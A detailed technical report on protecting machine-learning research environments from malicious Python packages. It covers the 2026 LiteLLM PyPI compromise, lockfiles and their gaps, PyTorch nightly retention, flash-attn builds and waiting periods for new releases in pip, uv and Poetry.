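The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the theft of the project's publishing credentials to Trivy, the security scanner in its pipeline, and says the attacker bypassed that pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI. The malware collected credentials and tried to install itself permanently and start privileged containers on every node of a Kubernetes cluster, which in a research group could mean every machine in the training cluster.

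Suppose a researcher locked a project on Monday, when the newest version was 1.82.6. At 11:00 on Tuesday, a training job builds a fresh environment from that lockfile. The installer fetches 1.82.6 and ignores the two newer versions, even if the project's requirements allow them.

A colleague creates a lockfile for a new project at 11:00 on Tuesday. The tool selects version 1.82.8 and records its hash. Everyone who installs from the lockfile gets the malware, and the hash check succeeds every time. Since version 25.3, pip can create a lockfile from a package's metadata without downloading the package, if the index provides the metadata separately. In that case, the malware first reaches a machine when someone installs from the lockfile.

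After PyPI withdraws the release, installers that use PyPI can no longer find it, and the colleague's project stops installing. A mirror or local cache that kept a copy can still supply it. In that case the lockfile does harm, because it pins the bad version when an ordinary installation would have moved on to a clean one. Monday's lockfile protects the project only until somebody regenerates it. Even adding one package, which researchers do all the time, means choosing versions for that package and any new dependencies.

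Something close to both cases happened on one laptop. The FutureSearch engineer's main project used LiteLLM 1.70.4 and excluded versions 1.77.3 and later, and it stayed clean. But the engineer's code editor, Cursor, also started a small helper tool through `uvx`, a uv command that runs a Python program in a temporary environment. The tool depended on LiteLLM and had no lockfile. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload, uv downloaded the malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8 along with the tool's other dependencies. A bug in the malware made each Python process start another, and the laptop froze with about 11,000 of them running. When the engineer reopened Cursor after cleaning up, it started the malicious package again.

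A lockfile protects only the project it belongs to. Editors, AI assistants and command-line tools often install their own packages, and all of them can access the same SSH keys. Lockfiles seem to have worked where every component had one. LangWatch (2026), a company that makes monitoring tools for AI applications, credits its `uv.lock` files with keeping out the compromised release, and LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its requirements file pinned the versions.

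### How many installs took the newest version

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before its staff quarantined them. From this it inferred that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned. The arithmetic is simple:

- 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 783 a minute.
- LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, which gives 1,488 to 1,984 a minute, and PyPI uses about 1,700.
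- 783 divided by 1,700 is 46%. The two ends of the range give 53% and 39%.

The weakest step is the comparison with an average week. The attack happened around midday in Europe on a working day, when more automated builds run than at night or on a Sunday. Trend Micro, a security company, reported 3,408,615 LiteLLM downloads on a single day around the attack, an average of 2,367 a minute. Using that rate would lower the unpinned share to 33%.

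FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted far fewer malicious downloads from the same public download logs, 46,996 in 46 minutes, mainly because it used a shorter window. It took 11:25 UTC as the time of the quarantine, and LiteLLM also says the packages were live for about 40 minutes. The quarantine must have come later, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded the malicious wheel from PyPI at 11:58 to confirm that it was still there, and emailed PyPI's security address in the same minute. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from the upload of version 1.82.7. Counted that way, the quarantine came at 13:11. A cyber alert from NHS England (2026) gave 13:38, and LiteLLM, to be safe, asked anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check.

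The two counts are reasonably consistent. If both are right, about 72,000 downloads came in the 106 minutes after FutureSearch stopped counting, or 679 a minute, compared with 1,022 a minute before. The logs don't record the cause of the drop, but automated copying by mirrors and security scanners soon after the upload may account for some of it.

The share of downloads that took a malicious version depends a good deal on which figures one combines:

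| Malicious downloads | Usual rate: 15 million a week | Usual rate: 20 million a week | Usual rate: 3.4 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI, 783 a minute | 53% | 39% | 33% |
| FutureSearch, 1,022 a minute | 69% | 51% | 43% |

PyPI's 40 to 50% is a fair middle value, but the evidence supports a wider range, perhaps a third to two thirds. The figure is also a share of downloads, not of people or projects. An automated test system that rebuilds its environment every hour counts 24 times a day, while a researcher who installed LiteLLM in January and never upgraded isn't counted. Some downloads in the window also came from people who had locked their dependencies, but at the wrong time.

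FutureSearch's breakdown by installer supports the view that lockfiles protected users. Version 1.82.8 had 23,142 downloads through pip and 8,901 through uv, while downloads of safe versions leaned towards uv, whose users more often have lockfiles. FutureSearch counts each of those pip downloads as an infected environment, which is an overestimate because mirrors and analysts can also use pip to fetch a file they never run.

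### Why 88% of dependent packages let the bad versions in

FutureSearch also looked at the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency, and found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version. It is tempting to read this as carelessness on a grand scale. The breakdown suggests something more ordinary:

| What the package declares about LiteLLM | Packages | Accepted the malicious versions |
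|---|---|---|
| No condition | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| An upper limit above 1.82 | 383 | Yes |
| An upper limit that excluded 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 74 | No |
| One exact safe version | 209 | No |

A Python environment can hold only one version of each package. If one library requires LiteLLM 1.80.0 and another requires 1.81.0, they cannot share an environment. Library authors therefore declare a range and leave the exact version to whoever assembles the environment. That person can record the choice in a lockfile, which overrides the range. A project that had locked its dependencies on Monday was safe even if all its libraries were among the 88%.

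Tighter ranges would not have helped much either. Upper limits are normally set to avoid incompatible changes, so most of them would allow a malicious release with the next small version number. Only the 283 packages in the last two rows were out of the attacker's reach, and many of those may simply have been out of date.

Still, the malware could reach users through these packages. Some are tools that people run directly, such as the one on the FutureSearch laptop. Even if a tool's author keeps an excellent lockfile, an ordinary `pip install` of the published package does not use it. FutureSearch counted only direct dependents, so the figure excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM through another library.

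### The npm study and what it means for Python

Some researchers doubt that pinning helps at all. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested it on npm, the JavaScript package index, and found that it could even increase exposure to malicious updates.

They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub as they stood in September 2022. For each one, they made a copy that pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version the project allowed. They then used an undocumented npm option to work out what npm would have installed for both the original and the copy at five points over the following year. Among other things, they counted "floating" dependencies, which are links in the dependency graph that would automatically install a new release.

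Their statistical model compares each project with its own pinned version and allows the effect to vary with *N*, the number of packages in the graph. According to the fitted model, pinning multiplies the number of floating dependencies (strictly, that number plus one) by

exp(−0.519 + 0.084 × ln *N*).

For a project with 10 packages, this comes to 0.72, a 28% reduction. The reduction is 12% with 100 packages, and with 1,000 it becomes a 6% increase. He et al. put the point where the reduction becomes an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had more than that.

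The increase comes from the way npm resolves conflicts. When two packages need different versions of a third, npm can install both versions. Pinning the direct dependencies makes it harder for npm to find one version that works for every package, so it installs more copies, and each copy can bring floating dependencies of its own.

pip and uv cannot do this within one environment. If the pins conflict, they report an error. He and colleagues say as much about most other package managers, where they expect pinning to have a marginal benefit and more conflicts to sort out, but no increase in exposure. The striking half of their result therefore does not carry over to Python.

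In the median GitHub project, 11 direct dependencies brought in 150 transitive ones, and pinning the 11 did little about the rest. A research project whose `requirements.txt` has ten carefully pinned lines is in much the same position. However, the study's count of floating dependencies measures how many could change, and fewer updates actually arrived in the pinned versions, 24.9 on average against 30.3. The model explained the number of updates poorly, so this is weak evidence either way, but calling pinning "futile" may be a little strong even for npm.

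Despite their study's title, He and colleagues recommend that application developers freeze the entire dependency graph in a shared lockfile, which 44% of the GitHub projects in their sample already did. Their simulations also suggest how much protection is lost because libraries can't pass their locks on to the projects that use them. If 100 well-chosen npm packages fixed and reviewed their direct dependencies, the average spread of an attack would fall by 30%, compared with 76% if those packages could impose their whole locked graph on everyone downstream. npm has no such feature, and in Python it would conflict with the rule that an environment can hold only one version of each package.

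Freezing leaves dependencies outdated and vulnerable, and this drawback applies to research code too. In the pinned versions, the average number of outdated direct dependencies rose from 6.0 to 8.8 and the number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.1 to 2.7. These figures assume that nobody updates anything by hand for a year, which would be negligent for a web service but is normal for the code behind a finished paper. A few known flaws are probably acceptable in an old environment revived only to rerun an experiment on a machine without valuable credentials. A shared environment on a cluster needs regular updates, and each update could lock in a bad release. Waiting periods, which a later section covers, are meant to reduce that risk.

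### Deleted packages that a lockfile can still install

The addresses in `uv.lock` create another problem because uv can use them to install a package that its owner has already deleted from PyPI, as the section on mirrors described.

Mankowski of CERT.at points out that an attacker could exploit this by uploading a malicious package, creating a lockfile that refers to it, and deleting the package before security companies have scanned it. The attacker then puts the lockfile in a Git repository that victims have some reason to install. Hash checking does not prevent this, because the attacker supplied the hash. North Korean groups already send job applicants fake coding tests that contain malicious dependencies, and a researcher who tries out the code for a new paper is doing something quite similar to taking such a test.

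A reviewer could spot the entry, but few people read hundreds of generated lines, and GitHub and GitLab tend to hide such files during review. Mankowski therefore advises organisations to run security scans on the lockfile as well as on the list of declared dependencies. Blocking researchers' machines from PyPI's file servers, so that they can install only through the internal mirror, would also stop uv from following an address that leads there.

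The problem seems to be rare so far. Most of the removed packages that Mankowski checked besides `umap` had few remaining downloads, which came from browsers and mirroring software. The same behaviour also let projects that had locked the original `umap` keep working after its author deleted it, and their recorded hash blocked the new owner's file as long as nobody regenerated the lock. An example in the PyPA's *Lock Files* shows that `pylock.toml` can store addresses too. Installers that follow them without checking the index would presumably behave as uv does.

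## Nightly builds, GPU-specific wheels and installs from source

A lockfile is useful later only if the files it records still exist, and it covers only what the locking tool knew about. Ordinary PyPI releases usually don't cause problems with either, but machine-learning software often does, because researchers install nightly builds that disappear within months and GPU libraries that download or compile more code during installation.

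### Why researchers install nightlies

A nightly build gives researchers a feature or bug fix about a day after PyTorch's developers merge it, while the next stable release may be weeks or months away. Support for new hardware also tends to appear first in nightlies. PyTorch uses NVIDIA's CUDA software to run on NVIDIA GPUs, and each CUDA version supports only some GPU generations. Builds for CUDA 13.2, with wider support for the Blackwell generation, were available as nightlies before PyTorch 2.12 came out, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. A group that had just bought Blackwell GPUs had good reason to use one of those nightlies. Developers of other libraries use nightlies to find problems early. vLLM's *update pytorch version* describes how developers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can run their whole test suite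 against the latest nightly.

Nightlies also lose support for old hardware first. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) set 7 September 2026 as the end of nightlies for CUDA 12.6, the last version whose builds ran on three older GPU generations, including the widely used V100. Owners of those cards have to stay on PyTorch 2.14 or earlier, or compile PyTorch themselves. PyTorch's *Dropping Python 3.13t (free-threaded) support in nightlies* (2026) immediately ended nightlies for an experimental version of Python. A researcher whose old nightly has vanished therefore can't always move to a newer one.

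### Dates and accelerator labels

A nightly's version number looks like this:

```
2.5.0.dev20240705+cu124
```

In the nightly version number `2.5.0.dev20240705+cu124`, `2.5.0` is the coming release, `dev20240705` gives the build date, 5 July 2024, and `+cu124` stands for CUDA 12.4. Other labels include `+cpu` and, for AMD's GPUs, `+rocm6.4`. Python has no standard way to state which accelerator a package is for, as Astral's *Using uv with PyTorch* explains, so PyTorch puts the accelerator in the version number and publishes the builds for each one on a separate index.

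A plain version pin such as `torch==2.14.0` accepts a build with any label, so the build installed depends on which index the installer uses. The default build can also change. From version 2.11, `pip install torch` on Linux fetches a build for CUDA 13.0 instead of CUDA 12, and PyTorch warned that machines with only the older drivers might have errors.

A package can require a particular version of `torch`, but it cannot specify which index should supply it. *vLLM and PyTorch Work Together to Improve the Developer Experience on aarch64* describes how Kaichao You lost much of a day to this in October 2024 on an NVIDIA GH200, which has an ARM processor. The installed GPU build came from PyTorch's own index, but if another package required a different version of `torch`, pip replaced it with a build from PyPI, which at the time had only CPU builds for ARM. pip reported no error, and the only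 symptom was that PyTorch could not find the GPU.

PyTorch 2.11 fixed this for stable releases by putting GPU builds for ARM on PyPI. For nightlies and custom builds, vLLM still offers a script that deletes every `torch` requirement from vLLM's dependency files. This stops pip from replacing the researcher's build, but the files no longer record which PyTorch version vLLM needs, so the researcher has to pin the build elsewhere.

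The usual remedy, as in the earlier `numpy` example, is to define an index with `explicit = true` and assign `torch` and its companion packages to it. Astral's example for Intel GPUs also lists `pytorch-triton-xpu`, which `torch` needs there, as a direct dependency so that uv can assign it to the right index. This approach requires more configuration and more files. A group that uses both CPU and CUDA builds has to lock and test both, and each build needs separate approval in a curated index.

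Some developers have made their GPU packages small enough for PyPI to host, so users don't need a separate index. NVIDIA, for example, cut the main library in cuML, its machine-learning package, from about 690 to 490 megabytes.

The wheel variants proposal, PEP 817, would remove most of the manual choice by having the installer examine the machine and pick a suitable build. PyTorch published trial variants of version 2.10 for a special build of uv. On machines with NVIDIA hardware, a plugin from NVIDIA detects the driver version and the GPU's capabilities. An organisation would have to trust that plugin as one more program that runs during installation.

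### How long a nightly lasts

In the forum thread *How long are nightly whls available*, a PyTorch maintainer said in 2023 that nightly wheels leave the index after 60 days but can still be downloaded from their direct URLs. Later evidence suggests that the index follows a slightly different rule and that access to the files is more limited.

PyTorch's *Links for torchtitan* is the index page for a library used to train large models. On 30 May 2026 it still listed builds from 23 October to 29 December 2025, with exactly 60 different build dates across those 68 days. PyTorch therefore seems to keep builds from the 60 most recent build dates of each package, and the old `torchtitan` builds stayed because no new ones had appeared since December. For `torch`, which PyTorch builds almost every day, this is close to a 60-day limit.

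Direct addresses last longer, but not indefinitely. In autumn 2024 a user in the forum thread could still download a `torch` nightly that was about three months old. By early 2026 the nightly of 6 May 2025 was missing from the index, and its direct address returned an error. That nightly was the recommended version for AutoParallel, an experimental tool for distributing models over several GPUs. A user trying to run it compiled PyTorch versions from around the same date but ran into one missing module after another, and the latest nightly didn't work either.

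Other projects keep fewer builds. According to *Release Administration*, administrators of ONNX, a standard format for trained models, may delete weekly builds from PyPI once the corresponding stable release is out. A message quoted in *Retention of pandas nightly builds* (Caswell, 2022) put the stored nightlies of pandas, a data-analysis library, at around 100 gigabytes, while most other projects kept five days of builds and scikit-learn kept only the latest.

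Stable GPU builds hosted outside PyPI can disappear too. In *Wheel packages are gone from download.pytorch.org*, a company that installed PyTorch 1.11 from a direct URL found that the file was gone. PyTorch's staff had deleted it by mistake and soon restored it. In *Packages removed from pypi.jetson-ai-lab.io indexes*, users of NVIDIA's small Jetson computers reported that `torch` was missing from an index. NVIDIA's staff replied that they lacked the resources to maintain every combination and suggested building the package instead.

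### Rebuilding an environment after three months

Suppose a researcher locks a project on 5 December 2026 with that day's `torch` nightly, and a colleague rebuilds the environment on 5 March 2027. PyTorch will probably have removed that nightly from its index by then, in the first half of February.

| How the colleague installs it | Likely result on 5 March |
|---|---|
| pip, with exact versions and hashes, from PyTorch's index | Fails because the index no longer lists the nightly |
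| pip, from the direct address of the `torch` wheel | Downloads `torch`, then may fail on one of its dependencies |
| uv, from a lockfile with the address of every file | Works if PyTorch's server still has all the files |
| pip or uv, from an internal index that kept the files and lists them | Works |

The user in the forum thread hit the failure in the second row. The old `torch` wheel required one exact build of `pytorch-triton`. The command did not include PyTorch's index, so pip looked on PyPI and found only version 0.0.1, the empty placeholder PyTorch had registered after the torchtriton incident.

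An ordinary proxy may not be enough for the last row, because the nightly will disappear from its refreshed listings in February too. The operator has to copy the nightly and its dependencies into an index the organisation controls. The researcher should also create the lockfile from that index, because `uv.lock` would otherwise point to PyTorch's server.

Storage for this is fairly cheap. The files that PyTorch published for version 2.15.0 give an idea of the sizes. A wheel for Linux takes about 539 megabytes on ordinary x86 processors and 484 on ARM, while the macOS and Windows wheels take 139 and 127. With seven variants of Python, this makes 28 files and 9.0 gigabytes. If nightlies are the same size and appear every day, the totals are:

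| What the group stores | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Linux x86, one Python version | 0.54 GB | 197 GB |
| Linux x86, Linux ARM and macOS, one Python version | 1.16 GB | 424 GB |
| The same three platforms, three Python versions | 3.5 GB | 1.3 TB |
| All 28 files | 9.0 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Only nightlies that someone locks, two a month, Linux x86, one Python version | – | 13 GB |

These figures cover `torch` for a single CUDA version. A second CUDA version would nearly double the Linux share, and companion packages such as `torchvision` would add more. The wheels on PyPI also leave out large NVIDIA libraries, which pip installs separately. Even so, all 28 files for a year would need only about 8% of the space of a full copy of PyPI.

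The option in the last row is the best value, but it depends on copying each nightly before it disappears. A script could do this whenever a researcher updates a lockfile. The script may also need to correct the format of PyTorch's index, which not every mirror can read. Ecosyste.ms lists a mirror made for this purpose in 2024 by the user community of Sonatype, a company that sells package servers.

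None of the 28 files for PyTorch 2.15.0 had a provenance attestation, so a stored copy with its hash is also some of the best available evidence of where a PyTorch file came from. A stored copy doesn't make a new nightly any safer on the day of its release. A waiting period, which the next section covers, would block the new builds that researchers want.

### Two different files with the same version number

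PyTorch's index carries some packages that are also on PyPI, and the two copies sometimes differ. In one case involving `triton`, a locking tool received a file whose SHA-256 hash began with `e2b0afe4` instead of the expected `7b70f5e6`. The mismatch occurred because PyTorch's index had a modified copy of the package under the same version number as the original on PyPI, not because anyone had attacked either index.

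A project runs into this when it uses both indexes. The locking tool records the hash of the `triton` file on one index. Later the installer, or a second step of the same tool, fetches the file of that name from the other index, and the hashes don't match. An internal mirror that merges the two indexes can cause the same problem if it doesn't always serve the same copy.

The installer can't distinguish a harmless hash mismatch from an attack, so it should stop in both cases. But a researcher who has seen several harmless mismatches may respond to a real attack in the same way, by regenerating the lockfile, which would then record the attacker's hash.

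The user in the `triton` case didn't need PyTorch's index and solved the problem by removing it and updating the tool. Projects that do need the index can assign each package to one source, though this requires the extra configuration described above. A mirror can apply the same rule for everyone by offering only wheels with accelerator labels from PyTorch's index and taking the rest from PyPI. One developer publishes a filtered index of this kind, but using it means trusting someone else's server. A project can also record both hashes, but this is sensible only after someone has compared the two files.

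### Installing from Git

Researchers install from Git when a fix hasn't been released yet or when the code for a paper was never packaged. If the address names only a branch, every new installation gets that branch's latest code. A full commit ID is safer because Git calculates it from the contents and history of the repository, so the installer gets the recorded source or an error. uv writes this ID into its lockfile automatically.

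*The lockfile that pinned a missing SHA* (Bob, 2026) describes a shared repository whose `uv.lock` pointed to a commit of `gptme`, another project by the same team. The commit no longer existed on the server, perhaps because someone had rewritten the branch's history. Every fresh checkout then failed, although nobody had touched the dependencies. A single command fixed this by moving the lockfile to the latest available commit, but it also added 36 dependencies and removed 129, far more change than anyone is likely to review while trying to get the checkout working.

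Bob suggests a weekly automated update, so that the team finds missing commits before a new contributor does, or pinning to tags, which maintainers delete less often. Keeping a copy of the repository on the organisation's own Git server also protects old experiments if the original disappears, which neither of Bob's suggestions does, but someone has to bring later fixes into the copy.

Another option is to build a wheel once and store it in the internal mirror. Pip can then check its hash like that of any other wheel, and later installs skip the build. Compiling PyTorch takes 30 to 60 minutes the first time. When vLLM moves to a new PyTorch version, its developers build several dependencies from Git instead of waiting for their releases. One of these, FlashInfer, adds about 30 minutes to the build, so they prefer to keep the finished wheel for reuse.

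When building from source, the installer also fetches build tools that the lockfile doesn't list, usually in the newest versions the package allows. A hijacked release of one of these tools could therefore run even if every entry in the lockfile matches its hash.

Mila's *Flash Attention Setup*, a guide from the Quebec AI institute, has a partial solution. It lists the build tool `ninja` among the project's ordinary dependencies so that uv locks it, then sets `match-runtime = true` so that the build uses the same version. It treats `torch` the same way, since a library compiled against one version of PyTorch may not work with another. However, someone has to do this for each build tool, and tools that the package itself requests can still be installed at unlocked versions.

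### flash-attn and the download inside the build

FlashAttention is a fast way of computing attention, the central operation in most language models. Its Python package, `flash-attn`, is a common dependency of training code. According to *flash-attn 2.8.3.post1* (Dao, 2026), PyPI has only source distributions of the package, and the latest is version 2.8.3.post1 from June 2026. Users usually install it with `pip install flash-attn --no-build-isolation`. The `--no-build-isolation` option makes the build use packages already in the environment, because the setup script needs to find the installed version of PyTorch.

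The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to Install Flash-Attention* describes what happens next:

1. pip downloads the source distribution from PyPI and, if a hash is on record, checks it.
2. pip runs the package's `setup.py`, which works out the address of a matching wheel on GitHub from the installed versions of Python and PyTorch and other details of the machine.
3. If that wheel exists, the script downloads it and the installation finishes within seconds.
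4. If not, the script compiles the library without announcing the change.

The hash check covers only the file from PyPI. The installed compiled code comes from GitHub in step 3, and the lockfile has no entry for it. Someone who took over the project's GitHub account and replaced the wheel could compromise researchers whose lockfiles were otherwise correct. pip's `--only-binary :all:` option would prevent this, but only by blocking the installation of `flash-attn` from PyPI.

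Researchers will probably end up at step 4 if their organisation blocks GitHub or if they use a PyTorch release later than 2.9, the last one that flash-attn's own wheels for version 2.8.3 support. Dao says compilation takes three to five minutes on a machine with 64 processor cores, or about two hours if `ninja` isn't working. Willison, in *Installing flash-attn without compiling it*, gave up on compiling after an hour and a half on a rented GPU machine. Mila tells researchers to submit the build as a separate job with 128 gigabytes of memory and a three-hour limit.

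If a suitable official wheel exists, the simplest remedy is to enter its GitHub address in the project file, as Mila recommends. The installer then fetches the wheel directly and can lock its hash, and no setup script runs. For users who can't reach GitHub, *flash-attn prebuilt wheels (Linux x86_64)* offers unmodified copies on Hugging Face, along with their hashes. The uploader also published those hashes, so a careful user would check them against the original files at least once.

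For other combinations of PyTorch and CUDA, somebody has to build a wheel. *flash-attention pre-build wheels* is one person's collection of such builds. Using it saves hours of compiling but is safe only if that person's build machines have not been compromised. Astral now runs indexes of ready-made wheels for `flash-attn` and other GPU packages that are hard to build. Its index for CUDA 12.6 covers every PyTorch version from 2.6 to 2.14. Astral's pip instructions use the unsafe `--extra-index-url` option, but a group can avoid it by copying the wheel into its internal mirror. A group can also compile and store its own wheels, which takes one long job for each combination it uses.

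Newer versions of FlashAttention are easier to control. PyTorch's *Flash Attention 3 Wheels* announced official builds that work with any Python version from 3.10 and any PyTorch version from 2.9, so a mirror needs far fewer files. FlashAttention-4 is a pure-Python wheel on PyPI that compiles its GPU code when a program uses it, so one recorded hash covers everything the package supplies. But version 3 targets Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and version 4 needs Hopper or Blackwell, so groups with older cards still depend on the original package.

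### Code fetched while a program runs

Some research code is downloaded after installation has finished. PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` function, for example, downloads a model's code from a GitHub repository and runs it. Until version 2.11, it did this by default for unfamiliar repositories with only a warning. It now prompts the user to confirm first, according to PyTorch. Nobody is likely to be there to answer the prompt during an overnight training job, so scripts for such jobs will tend to include `trust_repo=True`, which skips it.

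Hugging Face's Transformers library has a similar setting, `trust_remote_code=True`. Most models on the site use code already in the library, but a model with a new design may come with its own Python files. This setting lets the library download and run those files with the researcher's permissions. Unless the researcher specifies a revision of the repository, the library uses the latest one, so the same script can run different code after the repository is updated.

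A package allowlist or a lockfile has no effect on these downloads because they don't go through the installer. Pinning the revision to a commit ID keeps out later changes, much as a hash does for a package. The organisation can also keep its own copy of the model repository and block direct downloads. One person can often read the Python files that come with a model in an hour or so, which is reasonable for a model the group will use for months but harder to justify when someone wants to try five new models in an afternoon.

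## Waiting periods for new releases

A lockfile does not protect someone who creates or updates it on the day of an attack, but a waiting period, usually three or seven days, can. With a waiting period, the colleague who locked a project during the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 would have got an older, clean version. This only works if somebody finds the malware and the index withdraws it before the waiting period ends.

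### How much exposure a wait removes

Suppose a bad release stays public for a time *T* and everyone waits for a time *c*. Suppose also that *r* installs a minute take the newest release the rule allows. Then, roughly,

exposed installs = *r* × max(0, *T* − *c*).

No one gets the malware if the wait is longer than the attack. With a shorter wait, only people who install in the last *T* − *c* minutes of the attack get it. In the March LiteLLM attack, with *r* at 783 downloads a minute and *T* at 152 minutes, a two-hour wait would have cut the 119,000 downloads to about 25,000, and a three-hour wait would have prevented them all.

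| Attack | Time public | Left after 2 hours' wait | Left after 3 days' wait | Left after 7 days' wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, April 2026 | 42 min | None | None | None |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | About 55 min | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 h 43 min | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | 32 min | None | None |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 h 42 min | 1 h 42 min | None | None |
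| torchtriton, December 2022 | Up to 5.7 days | Up to 5.6 days | Up to 2.7 days | None |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | About 5 weeks | About 5 weeks | About 4½ weeks | About 4 weeks |

The Lightning figure comes from a comparison of five hijacks from 2026. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) found that the longest lasted 4 hours 35 minutes, so a one-day wait would have stopped all five, three of which were on npm. The torchtriton attack is a reason to wait longer, because it ran over the Christmas holidays, when fewer people were probably watching.

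The two malicious versions of Lightning, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, came out 13 minutes apart on 30 April. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, importing either one launched an 11-megabyte JavaScript file, first downloading a program to run it if necessary. The script collected cloud and GitHub credentials and used stolen tokens to spread infected code to other repositories. In an advisory republished as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the maintainers told anyone who had installed either version to replace every exposed credential, rebuild the machine and go back to version 2.6.1.

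The theft of publishing tokens that compromised LiteLLM in March also compromised `telnyx`, the Python library for a phone and messaging service. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the package almost two hours later. Finding malware therefore takes up only part of *T*. In both March attacks, about half of *T* was the time between the first report and the quarantine.

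The Agent Framework is Microsoft's library for building AI agents. On 17 November an attacker published version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 about half an hour later, and both were gone by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026). The malware started from a `.pth` file and looked mainly for Microsoft cloud credentials, but also took Hugging Face tokens. Microsoft's public repository had no matching release for 1.26.1, which suggests the attacker uploaded it straight to PyPI, though nobody had confirmed the cause.

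This attack provides a rough check on the model. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, so it would have had about 220 in 55 minutes. If 40 to 50% of those were of the newest version, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, there were 90 to 110 exposed installs. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which captured at most 50 requests. The two figures are fairly close, given that mirrors and scanners download packages without running them and some infected machines may have had no internet access.

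An ordinary waiting period would have ended before the XZ Utils backdoor was discovered. The backdoor was public for about five weeks until a Microsoft engineer investigated a half-second delay in SSH logins. *patch fast let it bake* calls it "the one a cooldown does not solve". Most machines get XZ through Linux distributions instead of PyPI, so pip's or uv's rule would not have applied to it, but a patient attacker could do the same with a Python package.

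### Woodruff's ten attacks

The most quoted figure for waiting periods comes from William Woodruff, developer of the security checker zizmor. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that waiting is free, easy to set up and effective against most of the large attacks of recent years. Woodruff examined ten attacks and estimated how long each could have reached new victims, which was less than a week in eight cases. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one, XZ Utils.

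The ten were prominent recent cases, not a random sample. They included the Python packages Ultralytics and num2words, several JavaScript packages, an automation script for GitHub and a container image. Woodruff called the set very small. It probably also makes the rule look more effective than it is, because an attack becomes well known only after somebody has caught it. A malicious release that nobody has noticed may have been public for a year, but it would not be on such a list.

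Critics on the forum Lobsters also objected that all ten attacks happened when few people waited, so the attackers had no reason to plan for it. One critic suggested that attackers might adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the usual wait has passed. Scanners could run the package with a false clock, but the malware could then check the time over the network. In *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), Datadog also expects patient attackers to delay their malware.

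Woodruff, replying as yossarian in the Lobsters thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, accepted that the sample was biased and that the result described only the past, but argued that even half the measured effect would have been very good for something that takes so little effort. Woodruff also doubted that attackers can easily gain more time before discovery, because an attack on a popular package reaches many people but is found quickly, and switching to an obscure package, where the attack may go unnoticed for longer, means reaching fewer people.

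A waiting period offers less reassurance to machine-learning researchers than to most developers, because researchers often install obscure packages. A seven-day wait on a library with 200 users may expire before anyone has looked at the release. A wait is still worth having for such libraries, but the figures for LiteLLM and Lightning are weak evidence of how well it works for them.

### What pip, uv and Poetry support

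uv, pip and Poetry now all support waiting periods, and Andrew Nesbitt, a developer who tracks package managers, lists the versions that added them. uv has long accepted a fixed cut-off date through `exclude-newer`, and since version 0.9.17, released in December 2025, it has also accepted a rolling wait such as "7 days". pip added `--uploaded-prior-to` for fixed dates in version 26.0, released in January 2026, and support for rolling waits in 26.1. Poetry added `solver.min-release-age` in version 2.4.0.

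A rolling wait moves forward each day and protects against new malware. A fixed date makes the installer choose packages as if it were still that day, which helps to reproduce an old experiment or find the update that broke it. Pip 26.0 introduced the option for these purposes (*whats new in pip 26.0*, 2026). A fixed date also keeps out later malware, along with later fixes.

Both pip and uv check the date of each file rather than of the version, so a new wheel added to a two-year-old release still has to wait. Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for any release older than 14 days, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026), although nobody had confirmed an attack on PyPI that added files to an old release.

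Security fixes need a way around the wait, because every day of delay leaves a known flaw open. In uv, `exclude-newer-package` sets a different limit for one package and leaves the rest alone. pip's option covers everything in the command. PyPI suggests running pip with the wait set to zero, `P0D`, and naming the exact version wanted:

```
python -m pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P0D somelib==1.2.1
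```

This also lifts the wait for every dependency that `somelib` brings in. If the fix needs no new dependencies, adding `--no-deps` avoids the problem.

Tools that update dependencies automatically can exempt security updates from the waiting period. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project, now waits three days by default but proposes security updates at once. Renovate, a similar tool, does the same. Several people on Lobsters pointed out that an attacker could label a malicious release a security fix. Woodruff answered that a maintainer normally has to approve a security advisory, so a stolen publishing token would not be enough. An attacker who controls the maintainer's whole account could still pass off a malicious release this way. An organisation can have someone read the advisory before lifting the wait, which takes a few minutes and is needed rarely enough to be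 practical.

### Where to enforce the rule

PyPI advises developers to set the waiting period for the whole machine instead of one project. This matters for tools that run outside any project, such as the one an editor started that infected the FutureSearch laptop. pipx's *Dependency cooldown* explains that pipx, which installs Python command-line tools, can apply one setting whether it uses pip or uv.

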